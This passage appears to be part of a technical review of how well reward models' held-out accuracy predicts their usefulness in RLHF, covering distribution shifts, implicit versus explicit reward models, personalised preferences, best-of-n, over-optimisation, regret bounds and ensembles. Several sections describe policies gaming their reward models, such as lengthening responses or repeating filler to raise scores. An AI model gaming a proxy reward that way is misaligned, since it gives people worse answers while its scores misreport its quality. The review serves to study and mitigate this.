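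*Generalization Analogies* (2023) tested reward models based on LLaMA, an early Meta language model, on 69 distribution shifts. The models did well even on extreme shifts, partly because they favoured low-perplexity responses, meaning text that a language model can easily predict. Changing the topic didn't expose this shortcut because it still worked on the new topic. Other tests did expose it; for example, the models often failed when someone offered "$100" or a free personal trainer for a wrong answer. Several methods did better than standard training but still scored close to or below guessing on 6 of 15 shifts.

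Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that many reward models still perform poorly when the subject or difficulty of the questions changes, or when the reasoning comes in a different format.

### Why some models fail on reworded responses

The design of a preference model also affects how well it copes with shifts. The models described so far are mostly explicit reward models, which compute their scores with an added layer. An implicit reward model has no such layer. It comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on preference pairs directly, and its score is

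r = β × log(probability of the response now / probability of the response before training)

where β is a constant. A response gets a high score if training has made the chatbot more likely to write it.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit and implicit reward models. The two did about equally well on held-out pairs from the training dataset, where the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit models' accuracy was lower by about 3 points on average and 7 at most.

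The other datasets differed in several ways at once, so Lin and colleagues also changed one thing at a time. To test new prompts, they trained models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles that the same labellers had judged. To test new responses, they kept the prompts from UltraFeedback, a chat dataset labelled by GPT-4, but had two versions of Llama 3 write new responses. GPT-4 labelled the new responses by the original procedure. The explicit model did better in both tests.

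One suggested reason was that an implicit model has the harder job, because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle that is much easier to check than to solve. The task was to find a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The implicit model couldn't produce a single correct route, but it recognised correct routes in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0%. So an implicit model doesn't have to learn to write good responses in order to recognise them.

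Their own explanation is that implicit models depend more on the exact words. Suppose training changes only the explicit model's last layer. After one training step on a pair, the score of some new response changes by

η × g × h(new) · [h(chosen) − h(rejected)]

where h is the internal representation of a response, η is the step size, and g is the probability the model gave to the wrong choice. The dot multiplies two representations and adds up the results, so it is large when they point the same way. A paraphrase of the chosen response usually has a similar representation, so its score tends to rise too. An implicit model raises the probability of the particular words in the chosen response. Probabilities must add up to 1, so making "Yes" more likely can make "Certainly" less likely, even though it means the same.

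In a small experiment, the researchers trained explicit and implicit models to prefer four handwritten responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both kinds of model reached 100% accuracy on those responses. On paraphrases of them, the explicit models again scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about 2%, meaning they preferred the disagreeing response in almost every pair.

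The effect was weaker with ordinary data. The table averages results for six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | Held-out chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
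| | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit chat models remained more accurate on reworded responses, though their accuracy fell by 8.7 points and that of the implicit models by only 4.4. The implicit models were clearly better on mathematics and code. Reliance on wording doesn't explain that result, and Razin and colleagues don't settle the reason for it.

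The mathematics models got 97% of held-out pairs right but on average did no better than guessing on chat and code, so a high held-out score may not carry over to other kinds of data. Unpredictable labels can't be the main reason they did badly on chat, since models trained on chat got 75% of the chat pairs right. The implicit chat models, however, scored 7 points higher on mathematics and code than on chat. Some test sets are easier than others for a given model, so a difference in accuracy between two test sets doesn't by itself measure what the model has learned.

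### When the prompt asks for a different style

A model can predict which responses people usually like but not which one fits a particular user's request. *RMGAP* tests for this on 1,097 tasks, using prompts that each call for one of four response styles. The styles differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. In a task about defining "armed robbery", a terse, formal response fits a request for a precise legal definition, while a longer, casual one fits a request for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop.

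A model that applies the same preferences for everyone picks the right response out of four 25% of the time. The best dedicated reward model did so 49.2% of the time and picked the right response in 70.0% of pairs. Its accuracy on pairs was higher for chat and safety prompts (about 73%) than for reasoning prompts (66%), where the four responses probably differed less in style.

Each prompt also came in three wordings with the same meaning. The best model ranked the four responses identically under all three in 58% of cases. A model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent, so consistency alone does not make a model good. Two implicit models were about as consistent as the best model but ordered only about 55% of pairs correctly. A language model with 235 billion parameters that ranked all four responses at once ordered 69.8% of pairs correctly but was consistent only 16% of the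 time.

It is hard to say how far 70% is from the best possible score, because the paper doesn't report how often people would pick the intended response. Language models wrote all the responses and the tailored prompts, and people checked a fifth of the tasks. Some prompts may suit two of the four responses about equally well.

### Personal preferences

Users often don't state their preferences in the prompt. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) built a test from 2,830 questions, each from a different user. Each question came with a list of what that user wanted the answer to cover. For each one, the language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that followed the list and one that deliberately avoided it. Human raters scored how well the responses met the user's criteria, giving 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 to those that followed the list and about 1.5 to those that avoided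 it.

The reward models saw only the question and the responses. The best of them, Gemini 3 Flash itself, chose correctly in 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the topic. It scored between 97.8% and 99.1% when it also received the user's criteria, so noisy labels can't explain the lower scores. Adding the user's past questions instead made the models less accurate. Using a separate model to turn those questions into a list of likely criteria usually restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the original score.

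The models scored 72% to 76%, well above 50%, without knowing anything about the user. One reason, Ma and colleagues point out, is that personal wishes overlap with common ones, such as clear structure and practical advice. The chosen responses were also somewhat better in general quality, since raters scored them 0.3 to 0.7 points higher for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. Some of the models' accuracy therefore doesn't reflect personal taste. The near-perfect scores with the criteria also need some caution, because Gemini wrote the pairs from the same criteria, and real people rarely choose between one response that covers everything they want and another that avoids it.

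### How average taste can fail a minority

A model that has learned only the average taste can have an excellent overall score. Suppose 80% of users like short answers and 20% like long ones. In 60% of test pairs everyone agrees, perhaps because one answer is wrong. In the other 40% the answers differ only in length, so the two groups choose differently. A model that always sides with the majority gets these results:

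| | Majority | Minority | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which everyone agrees | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pairs that divide the groups | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| All pairs | 100% | 60% | 92% |

On the pairs that divide the groups, a coin toss would predict the minority's choices better than the model does. Yet 92% is the highest accuracy possible for any model that doesn't know who is asking, so comparing the score with that maximum would suggest that the model had nothing left to learn. Testing on new annotators wouldn't reveal the problem if they came from the same pool, as InstructGPT's held-out labellers did, because the new annotators would also split 80 to 20. If the model were used in a service where the groups were equal in size, its accuracy would drop to 80%, even though the model and the pairs hadn't changed.

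Developers can find such a problem by measuring accuracy separately for each group. They need to know which groups to look for and have enough labels from each. If a group makes up 5% of annotators, a test set with 2,000 labels contains about 100 from that group. At an accuracy of 60%, the margin of error is then almost 10 percentage points either way, and larger if a few people supplied most of the labels.

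### From one preference dataset to another

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) examined shifts between whole datasets using weak-to-strong training, which is meant to imitate a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small "teacher" model learns from a dataset's labels and then labels more pairs, and a larger "student" model trains on the teacher's labels. Earlier studies had mostly tested students on the same kind of data they were trained on.

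The students' gains over their teachers varied a lot between datasets, and the gain on the dataset a student was trained on was a poor guide to its gains on others. A Llama student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its teacher by 3.1 points on that data but only matched it on RAIL, another safety dataset. One trained on UltraFeedback gained 1.7 points on that dataset, 0.6 on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 5.8 on HelpSteer3, which has labels from several people per pair. Students trained with the basic method did at least as well as their teachers in 23 of 24 tests on other datasets.

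The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 75.7% on that dataset but 54.4% on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Its teacher scored 53.0% on the Anthropic data, so the student did better than its teacher, but both were only slightly better than guessing.

Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset had pulled the students' internal representations towards features of that dataset. They added a penalty for moving too far from the original language model's representations, which raised accuracy from 54.4% to 61.2%. But in the same test with Qwen models, the student with the penalty scored 56.8%, below its teacher's 59.4%. So the penalty often helps, but changes in representation can't be the whole problem.

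### Harder pairs or a failure to learn

A fall in accuracy on new data doesn't prove that the model failed to learn, because the new pairs may be closer in quality or the new labels may follow different rules. A score of 61% would be respectable on *TASTE*'s graphic designs, where the ceiling is at most 69%, but poor on most chat data. Le and colleagues' datasets differ in nearly every way. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's helpfulness data, and GPT-4 labelled one dataset while people labelled the others. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show which difference lowered accuracy.

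When new test pairs are labelled by new people, having the original labellers relabel them helps to show how much of a drop in accuracy comes from the change of labellers. Suppose a model trained on crowdworkers' choices scores 75% on held-out pairs and 62% on new pairs labelled by experts. If the original crowdworkers then label the new pairs and the model scores 73% against their labels, 11 of the 13 lost points come from the change of labellers and 2 from the new prompts and responses. Lin and colleagues' test on news summaries avoided mixing these two effects by using the same labellers throughout.

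*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) compared four models, each trained on 10,000 pairs from a different dataset. It tested them all on the same UltraFeedback pairs, which a single public reward model had relabelled, so differences between the models can't come from differences in the test labels or in the difficulty of the test pairs. They can still come from the training labels, and a model would have an advantage if its training data happened to match the reward model's labelling.

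If accuracy falls because the new users' labels differ from the training labels, the model may still have learned the training labels well. That is a good defence of the training method, but the model still gets the new users' preferences wrong.

To account for difficulty, developers can collect several labels per pair in both test sets and compare accuracy on pairs where labelers agree to a similar degree. Suppose a model gets 80% of clear pairs and 55% of close ones right in both the old and new data. If 60% of the old pairs are clear but only 30% of the new ones are, its accuracy falls from 70% to 62.5%, although it judges each kind of pair as well as before. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model probably lost accuracy on a trained policy's summaries mainly because more of those pairs were close.

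The most informative control is to train another model of the same kind on the new data and see how well it does. Le and colleagues did this for all their datasets. The table shows the results for their larger Llama model, trained on each dataset's own labels instead of a teacher's.

| Training data | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on Anthropic's helpfulness data |
|---|---|---|---|
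| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 73.5% | 61.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 77.3% | 64.7% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 67.8% | 71.5% | 72.6% |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 loses 18.4 points when it moves to Anthropic's data. A model trained on Anthropic's data reaches only 72.6% there, so about 6.7 of those points could simply reflect harder pairs or noisier labels. The other 11.7 points were within reach of the same kind of model with the right training data. (Anthropic's training set is more than six times as large as HelpSteer3's, which may account for some of the difference.)

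A small fall in accuracy can be as misleading as a large one. The model trained on Anthropic's data drops only 1.1 points when tested on UltraFeedback, from 72.6% to 71.5%, but that is 5.8 points below the 77.3% that a model trained on UltraFeedback gets there. The drop is much smaller than the shortfall because the UltraFeedback test set is easier.

Averaged over all datasets and both model families, students trained on a teacher's labels scored 6.4 points below models trained on the new data. Students trained on their own dataset's true labels still scored 5.2 points below. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the change of dataset, so more accurate labels for the old dataset would not have removed it.

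Even this control doesn't show the highest accuracy a model can reach. On the test set of PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, the Llama model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 89.3%, while the one trained on RAIL, which has less than a third as many training pairs, scored 96.5%. A developer who had tested only the first model would have underestimated the attainable accuracy by at least 7 points.

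## Whether accuracy predicts results when the model is used

Developers use a preference model in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, a chatbot writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In policy training, an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) repeatedly adjusts the chatbot to raise the scores of its responses. A held-out test counts every pair equally, but both uses select for high scores. A response can get a high score because it is good or because the model scores it too highly, and the more strongly a developer selects for high scores, the more the scores of the selected responses tend to overstate their quality.

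### One error among 100 responses

Suppose a model ranks 100 responses to a prompt. It puts the worst response first and orders the other 99 perfectly. It gets 4,851 of the 4,950 pairs right, missing only the 99 that include the worst response. Its accuracy is 98%, but best-of-100 sampling, which returns the top-ranked response, picks the worst one.

Another model with the same accuracy could be almost harmless. Suppose it puts the worst response last and ranks the other 99 correctly, except that it reverses the order within each successive group of three. Each of the 33 groups contains three wrong pairs, so there are again 99 errors, but best-of-100 picks the third-best response.

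The first model still has some use if the developer chooses from only a few responses at a time. The table shows the results of drawing n of the 100 responses at random and keeping the one the model ranks highest. Quality runs from 1 for the worst response to 100 for the best.

| Responses drawn | Chance of drawing the worst | Average quality picked | Average quality with a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
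| 1 | 1% | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| 2 | 2% | 66.3 | 67.3 |
| 9 | 9% | 82.9 | 90.9 |
| 25 | 25% | 73.1 | 97.1 |
| 50 | 50% | 50.0 | 99.0 |
| 100 | 100% | 1 | 100 |

The quality of the model's picks rises up to 9 draws and then falls. By 50 draws, the model does no better than picking at random, although its accuracy is 98% throughout.

### Over-optimisation is not overfitting

This rise and fall is called over-optimisation. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, which a held-out test can reveal. In over-optimisation, the policy gets better at earning high scores, even on new prompts, but the scores stop tracking what people want. He connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.

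Overfitting in the reward model can contribute to over-optimisation. Lambert describes a test in which Anthropic's researchers split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained a policy on one model's scores and used the other model to check it. After about 150,000 training samples, gains in the first model's scores stopped carrying over to the second's. This kind of test can reveal errors peculiar to one half of the data, but it can miss errors that both models share. If both have learned to overrate long answers, their scores will keep rising together.

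The standard way to study over-optimisation comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. This model labelled the training data for smaller reward models and later measured the true quality of policies trained on the smaller models' scores. They measured how far each policy had moved with the KL divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the policy's own responses. For best-of-n, it is about log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 for best-of-16 and 3.6 for best-of-100.

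If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward from best-of-n roughly followed

gain = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the results. The gain is largest when d = α/2β. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets. Reinforcement learning had to move the policy further than best-of-n did, both to improve it and to spoil it. Penalising KL divergence during training did not measurably improve the gold reward that a policy had reached at a given distance. The best stopping point also depends on how much data the reward model had, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the allowed distance as something to set from the number of human comparisons.

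### Ten reward models with flipped labels

The curves describe what happens to one reward model as a policy is optimized against it, but a developer choosing between reward models wants to know whether the more accurate one will give better results.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same preference data after flipping a different share of the labels for each. Every model took a turn as the true reward while the other nine served as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations. For each one, the researchers measured the substitute's accuracy on pairs from RewardBench. They then used the substitute for best-of-n and for PPO, and calculated how much of the possible improvement it delivered:

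share of possible gain = (result with substitute − start) / (result with true reward − start)

The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The paper's abstract calls the relationship weak, which seems too pessimistic for 0.75. But substitutes with similar accuracy sometimes gave quite different results. The 90 combinations also reuse the same ten models, so they contain much less information than 90 independent experiments.

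The correlation also depended on how the researchers measured accuracy. For best-of-n on mathematics prompts, accuracy on mathematics pairs correlated with the result at 0.61, while accuracy on the other four categories correlated at between 0.24 and 0.34. Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Using test responses written by the chatbot itself didn't consistently strengthen the correlation. The quality of the responses mattered more. The most informative pairs for best-of-n compared a middling response with a poor one, but for PPO they compared a very good response with a middling one, probably because PPO moves the policy to where only good responses are left to compare. Calibration error had almost no correlation with the results.

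Wen and colleagues also worked out what to expect if a reward model's errors were pure noise. Suppose each score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and let s be the share of the variance in scores that comes from the true reward. A response that scores one point above average is then, on average, s points better than average. They solved for the relation with accuracy numerically, but it also has a simple form:

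accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s) / π

An accuracy of 75% corresponds to s = 0.5, so half of every gain in score is real. At 90%, s is about 0.9. In this idealised case, accuracy determines what share of the gain is real, and harder selection never reduces true quality, although quality rises more slowly than the scores.

In their experiments, quality hardly fell under heavy best-of-n selection when the model trained on unflipped labels served as the true reward. When a model trained with 15% of labels flipped served as the true reward instead, quality fell noticeably with nearly every substitute. Independent noise can't cause such a fall, so the substitutes must have made larger errors at the top of their rankings than elsewhere, as in the example with 100 responses.

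### Human votes on nine trained chatbots

A reward model is a convenient judge but can have blind spots. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human judges instead. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, then scored the responses with nine strong public reward models. For each reward model, the top-scoring response to a prompt became the chosen one, and a response from a random place in the ranking became the rejected one. They trained a copy of Llama on each of the nine resulting datasets with DPO, then put the copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. Over six days they collected 12,190 votes on the nine copies and three unmodified models.

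The differences were modest. The best copy scored 1,216 on the Arena's rating scale and the original Llama scored 1,178, so people would prefer the copy in about 55% of comparisons. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original, though by less than the margin of error.

Of the inexpensive measurements of a reward model that the researchers compared, pairwise accuracy on 16,038 earlier human choices from the same website best predicted these ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. Less detailed measures did far worse. How well a reward model ranked 20 chatbots overall had almost no correlation with the ratings, and scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with them among these models. Giving more weight to each reward model's weakest categories raised the correlation between accuracy and the ratings to 0.80, and Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit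 a weakness in any one area.

This is good evidence that accuracy can matter for real users, but with only nine models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures on the same nine models, so the highest correlation is probably partly luck. The accuracy data, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from one website, which favours accuracy on that website's data. They limit the result to their base model and to DPO, and warn that PPO may over-optimise more.

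### 113 models for best-of-n and 17 for training

*RewardBench 2* reports a larger comparison, with 113 reward models. Each prompt in the benchmark has one good response and usually three worse ones, so guessing scores 25%. The researchers also used each model to choose among 16 responses to questions in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other areas. The benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. Accuracy on the benchmark's mathematics questions predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well.

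The researchers then used 17 reward models to train a chatbot with PPO. The chatbot started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained on the same preference data with DPO scored 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced worse chatbots, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced chatbots at about the DPO model's level, as long as they suited the training set-up. Several of these reward models had been trained for more than one epoch, so a second pass through the preference data had not made them bad training targets.

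The chatbot barely improved with some of the top-scoring reward models because they did not suit the set-up. Results dropped most when the reward model and the chatbot had different starting models. Both descended from Llama 3.1, but the reward model was trained from Meta's instruction-tuned version and the chatbot from Tülu 3. Results also dropped when the reward model's training prompts came from a different collection than the PPO prompts. The researchers recommend using a high-scoring reward model's recipe to train a new one from one's own chatbot, instead of downloading the high-scoring model.

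Over-optimisation is hard to see in these results because, for each reward model, the researchers reported the best checkpoint from several training runs. If a policy improved and then deteriorated, the reported result left out the deterioration.

### Why the correlations differ

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) found a much weaker link in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, using a reinforcement-learning method called RLOO, and scored the results with a separate reward model. The correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the language models' improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

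| Study | Reward models | Use | Judge of the results | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench 2* | 113, from weak to strong | Best-of-16 | Mostly checkable tasks | 0.87 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 strong ones | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 with flipped labels | Best-of-n | Another reward model | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | The same 10 | PPO | Another reward model | 0.61 |
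| Shang and colleagues | 13, from weak to strong | RLOO | Another reward model | Below 0.4 |

Chance explains some of the spread. With 13 reward models, an observed correlation of 0.4 is compatible with anything from about −0.2 to 0.8.

Any measure looks more predictive when the reward models being compared range from terrible to excellent. *R-Align* (2026) compared reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict, and their accuracies on one benchmark were close together, between 73% and 76%. Among these models, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies. A score that also reflected whether the models' reasons were sound had a correlation of 0.95, which suggests that some of the correct verdicts rested on unsound reasons.

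The uses also differ in how strongly they optimize against the reward model's scores. Best-of-16 only selects from responses the unchanged chatbot writes, and DPO, as Frick and colleagues used it, trains on a fixed set of such responses. PPO and RLOO keep sampling new responses from the policy as training changes it to score higher. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters using one training recipe. The policy trained with the smallest tended to raise its scores by writing longer responses, while response lengths stayed stable with the largest. Larger reward models produced better policies, but those with higher RewardBench scores didn't reliably do so. *Nemotron-Cascade* concluded that a reward model's vulnerability to this kind of exploitation mattered more than its RewardBench score.

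Accuracy predicts results better when the test resembles the way the model will be used. Shang and colleagues found that accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set was much more informative than accuracy on RewardBench 2. Ma and colleagues report that their benchmark of personal preferences tracked best-of-n and PPO results more closely than other benchmarks did.

### Accurate models that teach slowly

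A policy can also fail to improve when the reward model makes no ranking errors. In their study of reward models as teachers, Razin and colleagues attribute this to low reward variance, which means that the reward model gives similar scores to the responses the policy is likely to write.

Suppose a chatbot gives two responses with equal probability, and the model scores the better one 1 and the other −1. In the simplest form of policy training, the push towards a response is its probability times its score minus the average score, here 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. If the scores are 0.01 and −0.01, the ranking is the same but the push is 0.005. A developer could multiply all the scores by 100, but that doesn't help if the model already uses its full range on responses the chatbot almost never writes and gives all the common ones nearly the same score.

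Razin and colleagues prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum ten times as long. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small training steps. With the further assumption that the policy stores a separate probability for every response, they prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while an almost completely inaccurate one is fast. The inaccurate one only has to give a very high score to one good response. They also prove that the best reward model can differ from one starting policy to another, which may be part of the reason lineage mattered in RewardBench 2.

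To test the theory, they trained five reward models on different mixtures of response pairs from the policy itself and pairs from other chatbots, taken from the UltraFeedback dataset. They also built a sixth model that ranked all the responses correctly but gave them nearly equal scores. The table shows four of the six models.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other chatbots' responses |
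|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other chatbots' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Built to rank perfectly | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one epoch of policy training, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true reward. Accuracy was negatively correlated with that improvement, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's own responses and −0.51 when measured on other responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The model with perfect accuracy improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate models did.

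These negative correlations may not hold in general, because there were only six models and one was designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. Among the five ordinary models, accuracy on the policy's own responses and variance rise together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The last column shows that a developer who relied on accuracy on other chatbots' responses would have chosen the model that was worst at judging the policy's own.

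Accuracy also becomes more important as training continues. True reward levelled off sooner when training used the learned reward models than when it used the true reward itself, and could then decline. Low variance in the scores doesn't affect best-of-n, which uses only their order.

### Errors that do no harm

Shang and colleagues extended this work by asking which ranking errors matter. Their theory covers a single prompt, exact gradients and a simple kind of policy in which each response has fixed features. It again depends on how strongly training pushes the policy towards each response, which equals the response's probability times its advantage over the average.

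Two kinds of error are usually harmless. A wrong score for a bad response does little damage if it stays below the policy's average score, the same threshold that mattered for the drawer-opening robot. An error on a response that the policy almost never generates also has little effect, because the response's low probability keeps its contribution to the training update small. The second protection weakens exponentially with training time, so a long run could still eventually find a rare response with a very high score.

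Some reward model errors help training. Suppose the best response to a prompt has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and every other response has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The push towards a response is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. This is 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, for the best response and 0.20 × 1.42, or 0.284, for the mediocre one. The policy therefore shifts quickly towards the mediocre response and can get stuck there, because the best one soon becomes too rare to have much influence. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy moves directly towards the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can save an arbitrarily long time, assuming that the responses share no features.

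They found a similar effect when they trained a language model to satisfy two constraints at once, where a constraint might be to start the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only for satisfying both could teach it both.

They used the theory to adjust pairwise accuracy so that a misranked pair no longer counts as an error when the rejected response scores below the policy's average. The adjusted measure usually predicted results better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlations with improvement were still below 0.4. They suggest that rankings may contain too little information about the true reward.

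### What a low test error guarantees

Mathematicians can also ask what a good test result guarantees in the worst case. The usual measure is regret, meaning the true reward of the best available policy minus that of the policy the developer ends up with. If training fully maximises the model's scores, then

regret ≤ (average error on the best policy's responses) + (average error on the trained policy's responses)

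where an error is the distance between a response's score and its true reward. This holds because the trained policy has at least as high an average score as the best policy, so it can only be worse in truth if the scores are wrong about one of them.

A test measures the average error on test responses, which may be very different from the responses the policies produce. If neither policy makes any response more than C times as likely as it is in the test data, each policy's average error is at most C times the test error, and the regret is at most 2C times the test error. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as before. With n = 100, an average error of 0.01 could grow to 1 if one response in 100 has a very wrong score and is always selected.

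Policy training has no such limit. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a bound that depends on the reward error and a coverage factor, which compares how likely responses are during training with how likely they are in the labelled data. This factor can be arbitrarily large even when rewards are bounded, because a policy can learn to write responses that hardly occur in the data. A low test error therefore guarantees little unless the test data cover what the policy will write. High accuracy guarantees even less, because it doesn't limit the size of the errors.

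Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that, in general, the worst-case regret of best-of-n shrinks only with the two-thirds power of the reward model's error, so halving the error removes 37% of the regret. They get a stronger guarantee if the starting chatbot writes good responses often enough. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a bound that depends on the reward model's largest error instead of its average error. The paper also covers a softer method, which favours high-scoring responses without always taking the top one. This method reduced over-optimisation in an experiment with a weak reward model.

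These are all worst cases. They show that a model with a good test score can still lead to a bad policy, but not how often this happens.

### Validation loss and ensembles

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) describe nearly identical reward models that behaved differently in use. They trained five models on the same labels from a larger gold model, changing only the random seed, which determined the order of the data and the starting weights of the scoring layer. They then applied best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses per prompt.

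Without label noise, the five models' validation losses differed only slightly, and the differences didn't predict which models would over-optimise. Some models did, but the one with the highest loss did not, and a developer who chose the model with the lowest loss would not have got the safest one. The result comes from only five models of 44 million parameters each, and it concerns loss rather than accuracy. Differences that small might not have predicted anything else either.

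The researchers' remedy was to use all five models together. One method takes the lowest of the five scores for each response. Another takes the average and subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

combined score = average − λ × variance

where λ sets the size of the penalty. If each model overrates different responses, a bad response rarely gets a high score from all of them. With a quarter of the labels flipped, these methods removed over-optimisation from best-of-n and improved the final result by up to about 75%. A plain average still over-optimised. With PPO, the methods needed a small KL penalty as well. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which held back the policy's improvement.

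When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a PPO policy trained on a single reward model named the right one and then kept repeating that it was a major hub for many airlines. Training on an ensemble of five reward models prevented this kind of answer. An ensemble wouldn't help if all five models scored such repetition highly, and models that share their data and design are likely to share some errors.

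### Whether failure in use shows that preferences were not learned

Someone could accept all this evidence and still say that the reward models had learned people's preferences, because optimisation requires more of a model than prediction does. A person who knows a friend's taste in films well can predict most of the friend's choices, but might be fooled by a trailer edited to appeal to that taste. On this view, a failed policy shows only that it was optimised too hard against a reward model with a real but imperfect understanding of people's preferences.

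The reply is convincing for some failures. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, the perfectly accurate reward model ranked every pair correctly, but training with it was slow because of the size of its score gaps. In RewardBench 2, a top-scoring reward model could be a poor training target when it and the policy being trained came from different model lineages, although its accuracy on the benchmark's responses was unchanged. The simulated HalfCheetah robot also failed, even though its learned reward ranked the policies correctly.

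That argument is much less convincing when the model ranks the policy's outputs wrongly. If a reward model scores the repetitive airport answer above a short correct one, it has made a wrong prediction about an ordinary pair of responses that people could compare in a few seconds. Optimisation exposed the error, but the model would have made the same error if that pair had been in the test set. The film example also assumes that the trailer is misleading. If the friend could see at once that the film was terrible, and the person still predicted that the friend would love it, we would conclude that the person had missed something about the friend's taste.

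To find out which kind of failure they have, developers can take responses from before and after policy training, ask people to choose between them, and measure the reward model's accuracy on those pairs. If the accuracy is high but the policy has hardly improved, the problem is the size of the score gaps or the training algorithm. If the model scores the new responses higher but people prefer the old ones, it hasn't learned what people want from responses like these, however accurate it was on the original test.
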